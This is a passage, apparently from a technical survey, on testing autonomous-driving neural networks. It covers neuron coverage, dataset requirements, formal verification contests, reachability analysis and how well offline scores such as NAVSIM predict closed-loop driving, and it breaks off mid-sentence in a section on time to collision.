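Testers maximise neuron coverage because they assume that a test set with higher coverage finds more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that assumption on eight networks, six that classify digits or small pictures and two versions of DAVE-2. They used two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets them wrong. They added to each method a term that rewards activating a layer's neurons more evenly, which raises coverage. By varying the settings, they produced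 2,095 test sets of 100 images each and measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network.

Testing eight networks with two methods and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive, both for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 33 were negative. For the two driving networks, no correlation was stronger than 0.45 in either direction. Higher coverage did not make the images more realistic either. Of the 64 correlations with realism, one was strongly positive and 44 were negative. Higher coverage also did not lead to a more even spread of predictions. In an extra experiment with digits, altering a balanced set of images to raise coverage made the network classify 45% of them as eights.

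These numbers are good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. They are weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing test sets, because the added term competes with the attack. Without the term, 65% of attacks succeeded on average, and at its strongest setting only 35% did. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

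Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found in earlier coverage experiments mainly to the deliberate search for adversarial examples. In its preliminary experiments, such examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images were very sparse there. A tester who fills the empty sections is therefore likely to fill them with adversarial images. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with methods that directly follow the network's gradients, the directions of pixel change that most affect the output. The coverage-guided method was less effective, according to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of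 Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

### What remains of the defence

The best defence of coverage is that its critics judge it by the wrong standard. Coverage measures how broadly a test set explores, so it need not rise with the number of faults found. Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault usually has lower coverage than a large set of tests that all pass. Adversarial examples are also a narrow stand-in for faults, since a network can fail on an ordinary photograph or because of a poor training setting.

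In a study by Kim and colleagues, the original test images exposed 44 of 101 deliberately damaged versions of image classifiers. Copies of those images with small adversarial changes exposed 46, although none of the changes altered the undamaged network's answers. Those copies would score zero in an evaluation that counts only successful attacks.

They are just as critical of a newer criterion called NLC, published in 2023, which measures how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. NLC's developers avoid such drops by ignoring tests that do not raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Running the two tests with smaller outputs first gives 62.5, and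 running them last gives 100. In 20 random orders of the same test images, the lowest NLC value was up to 10.42% below the highest, so the same images could pass or fail a coverage threshold depending on their order.

Recent work has not settled whether coverage guidance helps. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies. Of these, 36 studies of test generation counted the errors their generated inputs exposed, but only eight examined the effect of coverage guidance itself. If a study doesn't examine that effect, its tool's success may come entirely from the way the tool alters images. Guo and colleagues also found no agreed method for evaluating coverage criteria.

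The newest large experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested language models, so it applies to driving only indirectly. It compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain random noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, which suggests that coverage responds to almost anything unfamiliar. Coverage was much better at measuring variety, and tracked the spread of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance of categories in 30. For a driving network, low coverage may therefore indicate that the images are too similar, but high coverage is no reason to trust the network. Testers could often detect the same lack of variety by counting, for example, how many images show rain.

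### Testing the data set

The data set itself can be tested by counting what its images show. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, lists properties that a data set should have, but developers need to turn these into numbers. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes measurable requirements for this, each traceable to a safety requirement for the AI system. They can set a minimum number of distinct objects, specify labels for features such as occlusion, or set the amount of driving by country, weather, time of day and type of road.

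For example, a requirement for a pedestrian detector that works at night could read: "For each of three distance bands up to 60 metres, on lit and unlit roads, in full and partial view, the test set contains at least 300 different pedestrians." That makes 12 combinations and at least 3,600 pedestrian examples. The test set fails if any combination has fewer than 300. The requirement counts different pedestrians because one person waiting at a crossing can appear in hundreds of frames.

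This rule covers completeness, meaning whether everything necessary is present. Label quality needs a separate rule, for example that at most 1% of visible pedestrians may lack a box. Checkers can test this by relabelling a random sample. They must examine the images afresh, because reviewing only the existing boxes would reveal badly drawn ones but not missing ones. If 1% of pedestrians lacked a box, a random sample of 300 pedestrians would include none of them only about 5% of the time, so finding none is fairly good evidence that the set passes.

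Test data are representative if conditions such as rain appear in them about as often as on the roads where the car will drive. If a fifth of that driving takes place in rain, a rule could require 15% to 25% of the images to show rain. Representativeness can conflict with completeness. Hidden pedestrians on unlit roads are rare, so collecting 300 of them for each distance band makes them far more common in the data than in traffic. Developers can keep two test sets, one for typical driving and one for rare cases, or weight each group by how often it occurs when calculating an overall score.

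A data set can pass such rules about rain, distance and light and still contain no image of a person carrying a mattress, because the rules cover only what its developers thought of. Automatic labelling adds another risk. Abbaspour and colleagues describe production systems in which one model labels the images used to train another. If both models overlook the same kind of pedestrian, comparing them will show no error, so people need to label at least part of the test set.

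The same production systems collect the network's mistakes on the road, correct the labels and retrain the network on the corrected examples. This can improve the network quickly, but if the retraining includes test images, the developers need new held-out images to tell whether the network has improved or has only learned the old ones.

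## What can be proved about a driving network?

Testing with test sets or coverage criteria checks a network on a finite number of images, whereas formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A solver, a program that searches for proofs, may prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set, find an input that violates the property (a counterexample), or run out of time before doing either.

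### Local robustness

The usual property is local robustness. Take an image *x* and let every pixel change by up to ε. The network is locally robust at *x* if its answer stays the same for every image *x′* that these changes can produce:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max_c f_c(x') = \arg\max_c f_c(x)$$

Here *f<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the network's score for class *c*, and the expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel. For a network that outputs a steering angle *f(x)*, the angle has to stay within a tolerance δ:

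$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x')-f(x)| \le \delta$$

This definition only requires the network to give the neighbouring images the same answer as *x*, so nobody has to define a stop sign. But if the network classifies the stop sign in *x* as a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring images.

### Two neurons by hand

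Most of these networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Once the set of neurons that output zero is fixed, the network is a linear formula.

Consider a toy network with one input *x*, the distance from the middle of the image to the middle of the lane. It has two neurons and outputs a steering angle *y* in degrees:

$$n_1=\max(0,x) \qquad n_2=\max(0,x-1) \qquad y=n_1-n_2$$

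At *x* = 1 the angle *y* is 1 degree. If *x* changes by up to ε = 0.5, it can take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. Does *y* stay within δ = 0.5 of 1 degree, between 0.5 and 1.5, over that whole range?

The quickest method is to propagate intervals. Neuron 1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and neuron 2 between 0 and 0.5, so *y* lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The lower bound is too low to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample, because it combines the value of neuron 1 at *x* = 0.5 with the value of neuron 2 at *x* = 1.5.

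Splitting into cases proves the property. Neuron 1 is on for every allowed input, so only neuron 2 needs two cases. If *x* is at most 1, neuron 2 is off and *y* = *x*, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If *x* is at least 1, neuron 2 is on and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The property holds in both cases. With ε = 0.7 it would fail, since *x* = 0.3 gives an angle of 0.3.

A solver can also avoid the split by enclosing the neuron between straight lines. On this range, neuron 2 is at most 0.5*x* − 0.25, so *y* is at least *x* − (0.5*x* − 0.25) = 0.5*x* + 0.25, which is never below 0.5. This works where the intervals failed because the bound on neuron 2 still depends on *x*.

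Splitting alone quickly becomes impractical, because 300 neurons can give up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases. Modern solvers therefore combine splitting with linear bounds. They first look for a counterexample with an ordinary adversarial attack, then compute the bounds, split a neuron that the bounds leave undecided, and recompute the bounds in each half. They drop a half as soon as its bounds prove the property.

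### What the 2026 contest proved

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which solvers work on the same networks with a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. The solver α,β-CROWN won. Two researchers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool.

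Solvers now complete one benchmark much faster than they did in 2017. That year the developers of Reluplex, an early solver, checked small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

The winner's results on the benchmarks closest to driving were much more mixed:

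| Network | What may vary | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | Every pixel | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small YOLO object detector | Every pixel | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two traffic-sign detectors | Two numbers | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | No description published | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | Five numbers | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

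The traffic-sign classifiers have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most or all restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The best classifier recognises 96% of German signs. The benchmark takes three images per network and lets each pixel change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, apparently on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The order of the cases suggests that α,β-CROWN refuted nearly all the cases that allowed a change of 3 or more, and that eight of the nine undecided cases allowed a change of only 1. Nine images are a small sample, but they show that a network can score 96% without being robust to faint changes.

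The object detector did much better, partly because its property is easier to satisfy. The property requires only that the detector still detect the same object with enough confidence in at least one box, so a false alarm elsewhere in the image does not count as a violation. The detector is also a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its developers trained it on adversarial examples.

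Training a network to withstand small changes in its input makes proofs easier but can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, was 83.5% accurate after training for changes of 2 brightness steps, with robustness proved for 66.0% of the test images. With training for 8 steps, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%. A developer who wants a guarantee against larger changes may therefore get a network that makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

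The proofs also depend on the solvers being correct. In the cruise-control benchmark, the winner proved 34 of the 50 cases while two other tools reported counterexamples for 17, so they must have disagreed about at least one case, probably because of rounding. The organisers give full points for a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but do not treat it as invalidating another tool's proof. In a different benchmark, with deliberately hidden counterexamples, they rejected eight answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

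### From the network to the moving car

All these results concern a single calculation by a network, but a proof about driving has to cover the closed loop between the network and the car. Reachability analysis does this by computing every state the car could reach from a set of starting states.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give an example with adaptive cruise control. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and it outputs a commanded acceleration *a<sub>c</sub>*. Three equations describe how each car's position *x*, speed *v* and acceleration *a* change:

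$$\dot{x}=v \qquad \dot{v}=a \qquad \dot{a}=-2a+2a_c-0.0001\,v^2$$

The acceleration follows the command with a short lag, and the last term represents air drag. At the start, the front car is 79 to 100 metres ahead and drives at about 32 metres per second, compared with 30 for the ego vehicle. The front car then brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the distance between them must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the ego vehicle's speed.

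The tool starts with the whole range of distances and speeds. It computes bounds on the network's output for that range, feeds them into the equations, and encloses all the states the two cars could be in a tenth of a second later. That enclosure is the starting set for the next step, and 50 steps cover the five seconds. If no enclosure touches the forbidden distances, the property is proved. Each enclosure includes some states that the cars cannot reach, and this excess can grow from step to step until the result is useless. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps but requires more computation.

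All four tools in the contest proved the cruise-control property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, but the scenario is very mild. By the same equations, an ego vehicle that held a constant 30.2 metres per second would still be about 67 metres behind the car in front when the analysis ends, and the rule requires 52. It would break the rule about a second and a half later. The proof therefore rules out errors such as accelerating hard, but it doesn't show that the network brakes when it has to.

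Lane keeping also involves steering. The nearest case in the contest is a simplified car that has to reach a target position and heading within ten seconds. Three tools proved that it does, from a starting area only 0.05 units wide in each direction. In this model, the network sets the turning rate directly, without tyre slip or steering lag, so the proof would not cover conditions such as an icy bend.

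Small changes to a model can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modelled the network as reacting continuously and found that the same network fails.

Size is another limit. The networks in this contest have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, whereas even the small images in the YOLO benchmark each contain more than 8,000 numbers.

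### Replacing the camera

The cruise-control network receives the exact distance, but a real car has to estimate it, often from a camera. No simple equation gives the image a camera will record from a given position, so researchers replace the camera with something a solver can handle.

The simplest replacement is an error bound. Suppose perception measures the distance to the car in front to within 2 metres. When the true distance is 60 metres, the tool gives the controller every value from 58 to 62 and carries all the resulting commands forward. If the car stays safe under all of them, it is safe with any perception system that keeps to the bound. The 2-metre bound must still be established by testing, and the result does not cover a system that misses the car in front entirely.

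A more elaborate replacement is a second neural network that generates camera images. Ladner and colleagues include such a benchmark for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway, a task much like lane keeping. The generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into an image, which the controller turns into a command. Together they form one network with four inputs. The benchmark's proposers approximated this network with linear formulas, each with an error band. Several solvers proved that the output stays within the band in 59 of 60 cases, and the remaining case was refuted because the band was too narrow. An analysis of the aircraft's motion can then use the formulas in place of the camera and the network.

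The last benchmark in the table above applies the idea to cars. A generator draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. In 12 of 21 cases the estimate could leave the permitted range. It is hard to tell which network caused these errors, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. A successful proof is also limited, because it covers only images that the generator can produce.

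### The trouble with pixels

The main objection to local robustness is that networks on the road fail because of low sun, a half-hidden cyclist or an unfamiliar object, and rarely because every pixel got slightly brighter or darker. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge may change by 150 brightness steps. That is ten times the largest change in the traffic-sign benchmark, so a proof for that benchmark's images would not cover it. The set of allowed changes also contains noise patterns that no camera is likely to record, so some of the counterexamples may not matter.

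Engineers would like to prove that the network marks a pedestrian in every image that contains one. No formula over pixels picks out those images, because "pedestrian" is so hard to specify. Proofs of local robustness avoid this problem by using a person's label for one image at a time and covering only small changes to that image. They don't cover the images that lie between the chosen ones.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, do not expect formal safety proofs for complex driving AI at this stage. They doubt that a general formal solution is a sensible goal, because developers turn to AI when relationships are too complex to write down. This argument is convincing for pedestrian detection but less so for cruise control, where a safe distance is easy to define. They also point out that fine-tuning a network changes its weights and invalidates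 earlier proofs. For small networks this matters little, because a solver can repeat the proof in seconds or minutes.

Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues note in *Tests and Audit Requirements* that the EU's performance requirements for fully automated vehicles never mention an AI component. The requirements concern the vehicle's behaviour, so a manufacturer who proves a property of a network in terms of pixels still has to explain what the proof means for that behaviour.

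### Better things to prove

One reply is to replace arbitrary pixel changes with semantic perturbations, which correspond to real-world changes. In one benchmark, a camera viewing indoor objects moves or turns slightly, and a detailed 3D scan determines how much each pixel can change. The winning solver proved 93 of 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. Another benchmark uses a generator to slant handwritten digits, and several tools proved 64 of its 72 cases. These properties are closer to what happens on the road, but nobody in the contest has proved one for a street scene with realistic movement.

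Statistical guarantees scale better to large networks. Two of the contest's tools offer conformal prediction, which uses a sample of errors to bound the error in the next case. Suppose engineers measure the distance error on 99 randomly chosen images and the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres. The error on another image drawn in the same way is then at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%. This method needs no definition of a pedestrian and no access to the network's weights. The new image must come from the same conditions as the sample, however, so a bound based on summer images is not guaranteed to hold in snow. A 95% bound also can't simply replace the fixed bound in a reachability proof. At ten images per second, a five-second manoeuvre would contain two or three larger errors on average, and they might well occur one after another.

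The third approach is to prove something about a simpler safety layer around the large network, instead of the network itself. Suppose a car can never exceed 20 metres per second, and a separate rule applies the brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is within 50 metres. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car travels at most 10 metres in that time. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it then needs at most another 40 metres to stop. The car therefore stops in time whatever path the network has planned, provided that the brakes deliver that deceleration and the distance given to the rule is correct.

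For more complicated motion, researchers train a small network as a safety certificate, which marks the states from which the controlled system stays safe. The solver must prove that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked region. In the 2026 contest, solvers proved six certificates and refuted six others for control tasks with two to six state variables.

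Any such layer still depends on sensor data to detect the obstacle. If it uses the same camera network as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian the network misses, so a proof about the layer is worth more when the layer has a separate sensor such as radar. The proof's value also depends on what the layer is allowed to do. In SMIRK, for example, the anomaly detector and the hand-written rules can only cancel braking, so a proof about them could limit false alarms but could not guarantee that the car brakes for a pedestrian the network has missed.

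## Does a good score for a network mean that the car drives safely?

A good score for a network does not show that the car drives safely, because most scores don't reflect when the errors occur or how the car reacts to them. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each process 900 frames at 30 frames per second, and each misses the pedestrian in 18 of them, or 2%. The first detector's misses are scattered, while the second's are consecutive and begin just as a pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Both cars brake at 8 m/s² as soon as they detect the pedestrian, with no other delay.

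At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car with these brakes needs 13.9²/(2 × 8) = 12 metres to stop, so the first car stops in time. The second car travels 8.3 metres in the 0.6 seconds before it brakes. That leaves 9.7 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 9.7) = 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h. In this situation, the car can still stop in time after 12 misses in a row, but not after 13.

### Equal errors, unequal driving

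The same problem affects networks that steer. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of training data, the network depth and the training method. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then let it steer on 25 trips while an automatic expert controlled the speed. Their main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data.

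Mean squared error, the usual score for such networks, had a correlation of only 0.39 (ignoring the sign) with the share of trips completed, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation. Three of the networks had almost the same squared error in the new town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of the 25 trips. In another pair with similar errors, one network completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. It typically crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, a mistake too brief to change the average error much.

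Codevilla and colleagues also tried other scores and other test images:

| Offline score | Test images | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
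| Share of frames with a large error relative to the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

The side cameras probably help because they point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the car would see if it went off course. A good driver rarely goes off course, so a front camera records few such images. A network can therefore score well on the front camera's images even if it cannot steer the car back on course.

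These correlations cover only the half of the networks with the better offline scores. Leaving out the worse half tends to lower a correlation, but a developer would be choosing from the better half anyway. In 12 comparisons of two to four networks each, the network with the lowest squared error drove best six times, while a random choice would have been right about four times. The network with the best relative-error score, shown in the last row of the table, drove best ten times.

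### Passing offline and leaving the lane

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared pass and fail verdicts from offline and closed-loop tests. They ran three of the Udacity steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, through 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed in the closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

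| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The verdicts differed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios, almost always because the offline test gave too favourable a result. In one scenario, the error was below one degree in every frame, but errors in the same direction accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

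Passing offline was a very weak sign of safe driving. Of the 194 runs that passed offline, 150 (77%) failed in the closed loop, compared with 83% of all 270 runs. Failing offline was more informative, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline also failed in the closed loop, but about 63 would have done so even if the two results were unrelated.

The size of the disagreement depends on the scenarios and the limits. In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the offline and online verdicts differed in only 34% of 50 scenarios for Chauffeur and 44% for Autumn. The offline limit is also lenient at higher speeds, because Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a car that drifts one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. At 60 km/h, the same error would take the car two metres off course. They report that halving the limit changes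 the counts but not the conclusion.

The researchers also looked for conditions under which the cheaper offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios, about 350 hours of simulation, none of their rules predicted agreement between offline and online results with more than 71% accuracy. The best of these rules applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside. Their most reliable rule overall predicted disagreement, which occurred in about 95% of Autumn's scenarios on curved roads.

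### A replication with a small real car

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2019 study and came to a different conclusion. They criticised the earlier study for averaging the error over a whole drive, which can hide the mistakes that cause a failure. For example, if a network is wrong by 1 degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the last three, its average error is 1.45 degrees. This is below the limit of 2.5 degrees, so the network passes even though the car leaves the road.

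They also questioned the 2019 study's use of the simulator autopilot's steering angles as the correct ones. The autopilot stayed in its lane and the network did not, so the two received different images. An angle that is right for the middle of the lane can be wrong for a car that is drifting out of it.

Stocco and colleagues therefore examined only the last three seconds before each failure. For each image, they found the most similar image in the training data and took its steering angle as the correct one. They tested Autumn and Chauffeur in a simulator and on a radio-controlled car that drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre track. To cause failures, they added disturbances such as fog and blur to the camera images. Offline errors and driving failures now largely agreed, in simulation and on the track, with few missed failures and few false alarms. But the evidence on false alarms is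 limited because it comes from only four laps without disturbances.

The two findings are compatible because steering errors show up in individual frames before a car leaves the road, but an average over the whole drive can hide them. Stocco and colleagues' method is good for explaining a failure, but it can't replace the closed-loop test, because a developer has to let the car drive to find out which three seconds to examine.

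### When offline tests are still useful

Offline tests are a sensible first filter, because a network that makes large errors on recorded images is unlikely to drive well. They take far less time than simulations, which took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 to 30 minutes per scenario. Offline tests can also use real camera images, whereas most closed-loop tests use simulated ones.

Tests on recorded drives are more useful with better recordings and scores. Results from Codevilla and colleagues suggest using recordings that show the car off course, and results from Stocco and colleagues suggest reporting the worst few seconds as well as the average. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a score for recorded drives that does not need high-quality perception data or a model that predicts what other road users will do.

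Offline scores may also be more reliable for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, gave one family of models more data and computing power and found that offline error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

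### Planning a path without looking at the road

Many end-to-end models plan a path, and researchers have usually scored them by the average distance between that path and the one a recorded human driver took. A model can do well on this score without any data about the road. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues gave a simple network only the car's own speed and acceleration. The network matched the best planners on nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore.

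A network can score well at predicting a human driver's motion and still drive unsafely, because a car's motion over the next few seconds mostly continues its present motion. Suppose the human driver has seen a red light and is braking at 2 m/s² from a speed of 10 m/s. In the next three seconds the car will travel 30 − 9 = 21 metres. A network can calculate this from speed and acceleration alone and get an almost perfect score, because the human has already reacted to the light. If the same network were driving, nobody would have started braking, and the car would go through the red light.

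A model can also get a poor score for good driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a recorded path is one driver's choice and often not the only good one. If the recorded driver overtook a parked van immediately and the model waits for an oncoming car to pass, the model gets a large error even though waiting is safe.

### NAVSIM's compromise

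NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, still uses real recordings but judges where the planned path would lead. The model sees recorded sensor data and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while all other road users move as they did in the recording. Wang and colleagues give the formula for the score:

$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

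*NC* is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault and *DAC* for staying on the drivable surface. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The remaining terms are for keeping enough time before a possible collision (*TTC*), comfort (*C*) and progress along the route (*EP*). An otherwise perfect plan that makes only 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83. A plan that keeps the car stationary can still score 7/12, or 0.58, if nothing hits the car.

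In the second version, disobeying traffic lights or driving in the wrong direction can also reduce the score to zero, and the average also includes lane keeping and another comfort measure. The model is not penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same recording. Guan and colleagues describe another benchmark, WOD-E2E, which focuses on rare situations and includes human ratings of the driving.

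NAVSIM is fast and avoids artificial images, but the other road users cannot react. If the model cuts in closely ahead of another car, that car continues as recorded, and the manoeuvre may look safe. On a real road, the other driver might brake hard or swerve. Each test also ends after four seconds, so it doesn't cover the later consequences of the model's plan.

### How well the newer scores predict driving

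Wang and colleagues checked how well these scores predict closed-loop driving by collecting published results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark with a driving score for completing 220 short routes in CARLA without infractions. They calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the planners and range from 1 (identical order) to −1 (reversed order).

| Offline score | Planners | Rank correlation with driving score |
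|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path (lower is better) | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM, first version | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable surface only | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time before a possible collision only | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions only | 8 | 0.45 |

Distance from the human's path is a poor guide. The seven pairs of values that Wang and colleagues list give a correlation of −0.14 rather than −0.36, so the relationship may be even weaker. The first version of NAVSIM is a much better guide, and its correlation is the same if the planners are ranked by the share of routes they completed without any infraction.

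However, eight planners are a very small sample. By a standard approximation, the correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the correlation of 0.45 for collisions is compatible with one from −0.4 to 0.9. One planner, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, and without it the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to SafeDrive's cautious style, which they say led to penalties for slow driving. But the scoring rules they describe for these eight planners record slow driving separately, so this explanation is doubtful.

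There is even less evidence for the second version of NAVSIM, because only five planners in the collection have both a score on it and a closed-loop score. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.40, but without SafeDrive, the other four planners are in the same order on both.

A high correlation also only means that the planner that does better on one test usually does better on the other, not that either planner is safe. SparseDriveV2, the best of the eight in closed-loop driving, scored 98.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in NAVSIM but completed only 70% of its Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. Part of the difference may come from the length of the tests. If a planner causes a collision in 1.5% of four-second stretches, and the stretches are independent, its chance of at least one collision in a minute is about 20%.

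### Counting the errors that change the plan

Researchers can also improve how they score a perception network by weighting each error by its effect on the car's plan. Guan and colleagues warn that the usual detection scores may be only weakly related to planning. One remedy is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the two plans differ.

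In the opening example, the planner stops the car after 12 metres if the network detects the pedestrian. If the network misses the pedestrian, the planner would take the car almost 28 metres in two seconds, so the miss counts as an error of about 16 metres. Missing someone behind a fence doesn't change the plan and counts as zero. A false alarm in the car's lane counts heavily because it causes needless braking, but one on a distant lawn doesn't count.

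A measure based on plans is closer to what matters on the road, but it is still an offline measure and may not predict driving better. Codevilla and colleagues tried two similar ideas for steering, weighting each error by the car's speed and adding up errors over successive frames. Neither improved on the plain absolute error, even though an error takes a fast car further off course and repeated errors accumulate. A measure based on plans also depends on the planner. If the planner keeps track of a pedestrian for half a second after the last detection, a short gap in detection does no harm, but the same gap could be fatal with a planner that drops the pedestrian immediately.

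Most scores also leave out delay. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a correct detection can come too late. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) studied delay in the lidar detectors of Apollo and Autoware. A system that receives ten scans per second has to drop any scan that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process. In both systems, detection took longer when there were more objects. Apollo also waits for the lidar result before it combines the data from its sensors.

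Pham and colleagues altered recorded lidar scans so that the detectors reported more objects. This increased the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and caused a 9% rise in dropped scans, which made the predicted paths of other road users deviate significantly. Ordinary test data would hardly have revealed the problem, because it contained almost no crowded streets, where delay matters most. Apollo detected more than 50 objects in less than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 recorded scans.

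### Attacks that fool the network but perhaps not the car

Studies of attacks also often test only the network. *SoK* (2022) reviewed 63 works on attacking or defending the AI in automated driving, for example by making an object detector miss something. Attackers usually aim to affect the whole vehicle, such as by causing a crash, but 90.5% of the works measured the effect on a single component. Only 16 of the 63 (25.4%) measured the effect on driving in some form, so at least ten measured both. The review suggests that most researchers chose component tests because these tests don't require a vehicle or a simulator.

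How an attack on a detector affects the car depends on how the car uses the detections. Suppose stickers hide a stop sign from the detector in 90% of frames, independently of one another, and the car has 30 frames in which to react. If the car brakes after a single detection, it will stop on about 96% of approaches. If it waits for three detections in a row to avoid false alarms, it will stop on fewer than 3%. A study that reports only the 90% therefore cannot show whether the attack is dangerous. Similarly, a study that reports only that a defence lowers this figure to 50% cannot show how much safer the defence makes the car.

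## How are driver-assistance systems tested?

Researchers mostly test driver-assistance systems in closed-loop simulation, while regulators and consumer organisations test finished cars on closed tracks. The usual criterion for emergency braking is whether the car hits something, or its speed on impact. For lane keeping, it is how far the car strays from the middle of its lane.

### Time to collision

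Many tests of emergency braking rely on time to collision, the measure that SMIRK uses to decide when to check the camera image. It assumes that neither road user changes speed or direction. With a gap *d* to something straight ahead, the formula is:

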